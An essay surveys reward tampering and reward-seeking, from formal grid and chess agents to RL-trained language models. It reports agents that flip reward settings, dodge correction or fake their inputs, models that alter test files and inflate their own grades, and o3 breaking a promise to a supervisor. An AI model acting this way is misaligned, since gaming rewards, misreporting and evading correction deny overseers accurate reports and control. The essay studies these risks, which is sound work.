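A perfectly rational agent that protects its goal will protect a mistaken goal too. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine what the agent gets at each step:

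reward = diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area + rock setting × rocks in the goal area.

The settings start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both. The agent can also flip either setting by stepping on that setting's tile on the grid.

Suppose the world contains one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can get all three into the goal area. Once they are there, three plans give the following scores per step.

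| Plan | Reward that arrives | Score by the present settings | Score by what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Flip the diamond setting and gather everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Pass the user and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An ordinary reward maximiser maximises the total reward it will receive, which is the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state of the grid and Θₜ is the settings at time t. It therefore flips the diamond setting and gathers everything. An agent that plans at time k by its current reward function maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. It applies the settings from time k to every future state, so it gains nothing by flipping a setting.

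Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-rewriting programs and cite a 2008 work by Yudkowsky for its account of the risks. The idea stops the tampering, but an agent that foresees the effects of correction will walk around the user and gather rocks. With these numbers, the user ends up worse off than with the agent that tampers.

One remedy is to have the agent plan as though its present settings would govern all its later actions. It sees nothing to gain or lose from a change in the settings, so it neither steps on the tiles nor avoids the user. It passes the user, gets the correction and gathers the diamond. This agent is essentially the ignorant agent from the chess example, whose indifference had looked like a defect. But an indifferent agent won't protect its reward function from accidents. It may also push rocks into the goal area and have to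 remove them later.

Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about what the user wants and have it treat the user's corrections as evidence. This agent goes to the user as soon as possible. The approach closely resembles external reference semantics and has similar weaknesses. The designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a good correction as uninformative. The agent might also interrogate the user by force to get more evidence.

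The agent could instead predict what the settings would have become if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It concludes that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. Nothing it does now can change what would have happened, so it has no reason to tamper with the settings. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

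All of these results depend on assumptions about the world. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, an agent might rewrite its own to persuade them that it will cooperate.

### Pictures taped to the lens

An agent can also leave its reward function alone and feed it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and a special tile lets it add a fake diamond to what it sees, as if it had taped a picture to its camera. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

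Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had studied an extreme form of this, a "delusion box" that gives an agent complete control over its inputs. The box undermined three of the four kinds of agent they considered, including the reinforcement learner. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected.

Hibbard took up their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Suppose the box gives a constant reward of 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.5 without it. If the agent assigns probability p to the box's existence, using it is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most 0.5p + (1 − p). The agent will therefore prefer the box whenever p exceeds two-thirds.

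Hibbard's solution was to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. Such an agent gains nothing by taping a picture of a diamond to its lens, because its model represents the picture as a picture. This brought Hibbard, a defender of reinforcement learning, very close to the position of the 2001 book. He still thought, as he says in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, that others were too pessimistic about machines learning human values.

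An agent can influence the people who supply its reward or train its reward function. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user addicted to games, the user becomes easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. The researchers also built a simulated world in which the distance between two blocks stores the reward, so an agent can corrupt its feedback by pushing a block.

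Yudkowsky's reply about present goals covers only changes to the reward function. An agent whose goal is to see diamonds can tape pictures of them to its lens without changing that goal. His design avoids this because its supergoal concerns the world outside the AI. Treating people's words as evidence protects the AI against forged praise, but the user hooked on games really does give high ratings. To discount those ratings, the AI needs a good understanding of how people's judgement can go wrong.

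If the recogniser counts smiley faces as smiles when it is working as built, an AI that produces them is exploiting a badly chosen reward without tampering with anything, and none of these remedies helps.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the convenience of reward while treating it as evidence about the goal. Their agent assigns probabilities to several possible utility functions, one of them true, and updates those probabilities with Bayes' theorem when it receives a reward. Their bibliography doesn't include Yudkowsky's book, so this is another parallel rather than evidence of influence.

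In one example, a chess-playing agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Losing therefore has an expected value of −1/3, and the agent ought to avoid it. But it could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. If its learning rule treats every reward as accurate, it will then become certain that losing is worth +1. Because it can foresee this, it gives the plan a value of 1 and prefers it to a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent values its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, so merely calling the reward evidence does not change what the agent chooses.

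They fixed this by restricting the agent's actions. It can take an action only if the probabilities it assigns to the rewards it would observe match those implied by its beliefs about the goal. Under those beliefs, a loss has a one-in-three chance of earning a reward of 1, but the agent is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1, so the plan is forbidden. Among the permitted actions, losing is again worth −1/3 and the neutral position is better. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change your mind about whether there is any, but seeing milk should.

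In a toy simulation with 20 possible states, the ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which a rigged sensor reported the highest reward. With most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the designer to supply beliefs about the goal that match the agent's predictions of reward whenever the sensor is accurate.

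This goes further in one respect than the 2001 book, where Yudkowsky's AI has no reason to type its own praise because it understands where the message came from. The chess player also knows that it rigged the sensor, but its learning rule doesn't use that knowledge. Everitt and Hutter thought a rule that did use it would probably solve the problem directly, but feared it would be too hard for a designer to specify in most settings.

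## Language models trained with reward: do they come to seek it?

Theorists defined the chess players and grid agents of the formal models to pursue reward, but nobody defines what a language model pursues. Developers first train it to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then writes answers, a *grader* (a program that runs tests, say, or another model) scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. The 2001 book left open whether such a system would come to value the reward, the task or something else.

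Yudkowsky came closest to this question in his reply to people who thought curiosity might displace Friendliness. He saw two ways that pulses of positive feedback might cause this, and dismissed both. In the first, the pulses would strengthen thoughts about curiosity until those thoughts took over the goal system. In the second, the AI would start making choices to get more pulses.

Part of Yudkowsky's case against pain and pleasure as an AI's goal system was that the "strength" of a thought may not make sense outside neural networks. But language models are neural networks, and reinforcement learning works on them roughly by strengthening whatever led to a high score, so this objection doesn't apply to them. This doesn't show that they act in anticipation of reward, because reward could shape a network throughout its training without the network ever choosing anything in order to get it.

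### Does reward become an aim?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that agents trained with reward usually don't come to seek it. Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, which try out actions and make the successful ones more likely, without planning ahead. In these methods, the reward is a number in the update rule that determines how much the algorithm strengthens the computations behind an action, and the network need not receive it as an input. If an agent gets reward for eating pizza, training strengthens whatever led it to the pizza, which could be a liking for pizza or a habit of walking towards the kitchen. Training would strengthen a desire for reward only if thinking about reward had helped the agent get there.

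Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without pizza to pizza without reward. We can't infer this preference from a high score, because an agent that wants pizza and an agent that wants reward score equally well as long as pizza and reward come together.

The strongest reply is that this account of the algorithm is right but doesn't settle what the trained system will do. The writer gwern, whom *When is reward ever the optimization target* presents as Turner's opponent, argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and searches for the most rewarding ones is aiming at reward. A policy-gradient algorithm doesn't do this, but a language model trained by one has already learned from an enormous amount of text by people who plan, some of it about AI and reward. It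 may therefore begin reinforcement learning able to consider what the grader wants. If doing so raises its scores, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen the habit.

This reply seems right, and Turner has accepted an important part of it. He had argued that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, when its main goals were forming. He no longer relies on that argument for language models. He still expects that ordinary training alone won't turn one into a reward optimizer, but that needs to be tested in experiments.

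### Cheating and its motives

Suppose a model has to write a program, and a set of tests scores the result. If the tests are sloppy, the model might exploit the flaw by writing a program that passes them without working. It might instead tamper with the tests or the code that calculates the score. Reward-seeking is different from both because it concerns why the model acts. A reward-seeking model might write a good program because it expects good programs to score well. A model might also exploit a flaw out of habit, without considering the score.

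*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in flaws, one of which allowed reward tampering. Models trained in these games often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, but that the pattern is still somewhat incoherent.

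The best-known early experiment on tampering found much less of it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on increasingly serious forms of gaming, after which it rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials. Such a count can't establish reward-seeking either, because it doesn't show why the model tampered.

### Models that mark their own work

Giving a model control of its own score tests the old worry about indicators more directly. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, began with a proof about an ideal reward maximiser. Suppose one manipulative action always brings the maximum reward of 1, and honest work brings at most r, which is less than 1. The agent can return to the manipulative action at every later step, so a step of honest work gains it nothing in the future and earns at least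 1 − r less than manipulation now, or 0.8 less if honest work earns 0.2.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, an external measure of quality set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward.

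When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but the measured quality of the summaries was only about 0.05. With external marking, quality was about 0.20. On this task, self-assigned grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the self-rewarding models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

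Africa and Ting call this wireheading, which fits in that the indicator went up while the work got worse. But the result isn't evidence that the models wanted reward. The model writes its grade as text, and training made high grades more common because they received more reward. A network with no concept of reward could learn the same thing. Once nearly every answer receives a reward close to 1, the rewards also provide little signal for improving the summaries. Yudkowsky's idea of pulses that strengthen thoughts is enough to explain the result, without assuming that the models anticipate the pulses.

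A toy project changed one detail of this arrangement and got much stranger results. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate each of its answers from 0 to 9. Each rating became the answer's reward, but the rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number, so training didn't directly favour high ratings. Zhong ran this 60 times and got a somewhat different model each time. Some versions claimed humanlike feelings or professed love for the universe, and one answered by saying that its draft deserved full marks. Zhong didn't test which design choices mattered, but the runs show that "something else" is a real possibility.

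### What o3 did for its grader

To detect reward-seeking, an experimenter has to separate what the grader rewards from what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

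The documents have to describe both parties, because models given only one party's preferences tended to infer that everybody else shared them. Putting the preferences in the prompt instead didn't work well, because models could recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

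They then applied it to four stages of the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, taken from a version without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Their choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

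In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Difference |
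|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents. The large change came from the documents in which the grader favoured honesty, even though leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. So the model could be honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

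Højmark and colleagues also found a connection between cheating and reward-seeking. Redwood Research had separately trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by altering the test files. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to alter them. The increase also differed between the two models, which is a good reason not to infer a fixed amount of reward-seeking from a rate of cheating.

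These experiments are the best evidence so far that language models can act on the anticipation of reward, which Yudkowsky had said AIs do not do. They don't show that reward is the model's supergoal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. That would include a model that satisfies the grader to avoid modification and so protect some other goal, even though reward is a subgoal for that model. Turner's pizza test is stricter, because the agent must reliably give up the task itself for the reward.

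The upward trend also comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change Olmo's beliefs in a usable way. Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable results, and warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

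Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 provides some evidence of a different kind. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found the model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, so at least part of its success depended on that representation.

### Why variety might matter

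If some training produces reward-seeking and some doesn't, it would help to know what makes the difference. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form gives the change in how common a trait is:

change in trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are long, and long answers receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.4. The average reward is 0.44 and the covariance is 0.032, so if answers multiply in proportion to their reward, the equation predicts that the share of long answers will rise by about 7 percentage points. Length spreads without being rewarded itself because it tends to accompany something that is. In the paper's toy simulation, a trait that the reward function didn't include became more common when it was positively correlated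 with the rewarded quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in no answer couldn't spread at all, so it matters that language models already have information about graders when reinforcement learning begins.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If 1,000 training updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced by just 10 updates, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward could be reinforced by all 1,000.

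In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even when it is rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more varied the tasks must be. This result depends on how well the habit transfers between tasks compared with how quickly the model can learn each task's own skills.

One commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also generalises well, and nobody would call that reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked also generalises well without being reward-seeking. If every grader rewarded exactly what users wanted, varied training would give a reward-seeking model no advantage over a helpful one. Varied training is worrying when many of the graders are flawed, because a model that follows the grader scores higher than a helpful one on the tasks where the grader is wrong.

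Even then, the model might not desire reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can try to counter reward-seeking with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable. A model motivated to follow instructions can then score almost as well as one motivated by reward, so training is less likely to favour reward-seeking.

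### What Yudkowsky came to expect

Yudkowsky first revised his view of what an AI should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The proposal gave no method for using reward to instill a goal in a network. By his 2006 exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky stood by almost none of the 2001 book's positive proposals.

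In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that training a system on a precise target doesn't reliably make it want that target. He also argued that a system that did want reward would be deadly, because it could get reward by deceiving or replacing the people who provide it. Turner criticised the essay for assuming that reward would become the aim, but both agree that a trained system's goal can differ from its training signal. They disagree more about how likely systems are to seek reward, and how reassuring it would be if they didn't.

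*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mainly argues that AIs will come to seek something other than reward. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AIs instead of designing them, and that the resulting preferences will be only loosely and unpredictably related to the training. Their main comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing and gave them a taste for energy-rich food. Humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to delight its users might end up preferring some artificial substitute for delighted users.

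The 2001 book required that positive feedback never be able to alter a supergoal, but in the systems Yudkowsky and Soares describe, feedback helps to create whatever goals there are. Zhong's 60 different outcomes fit their emphasis on unpredictability fairly well. The o3 results fit less well, because the models moved fairly consistently towards pleasing the grader. But if o3 was pleasing its grader for the sake of some other goal, the experiment measured only the subgoal, and that other goal could still be as strange as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.
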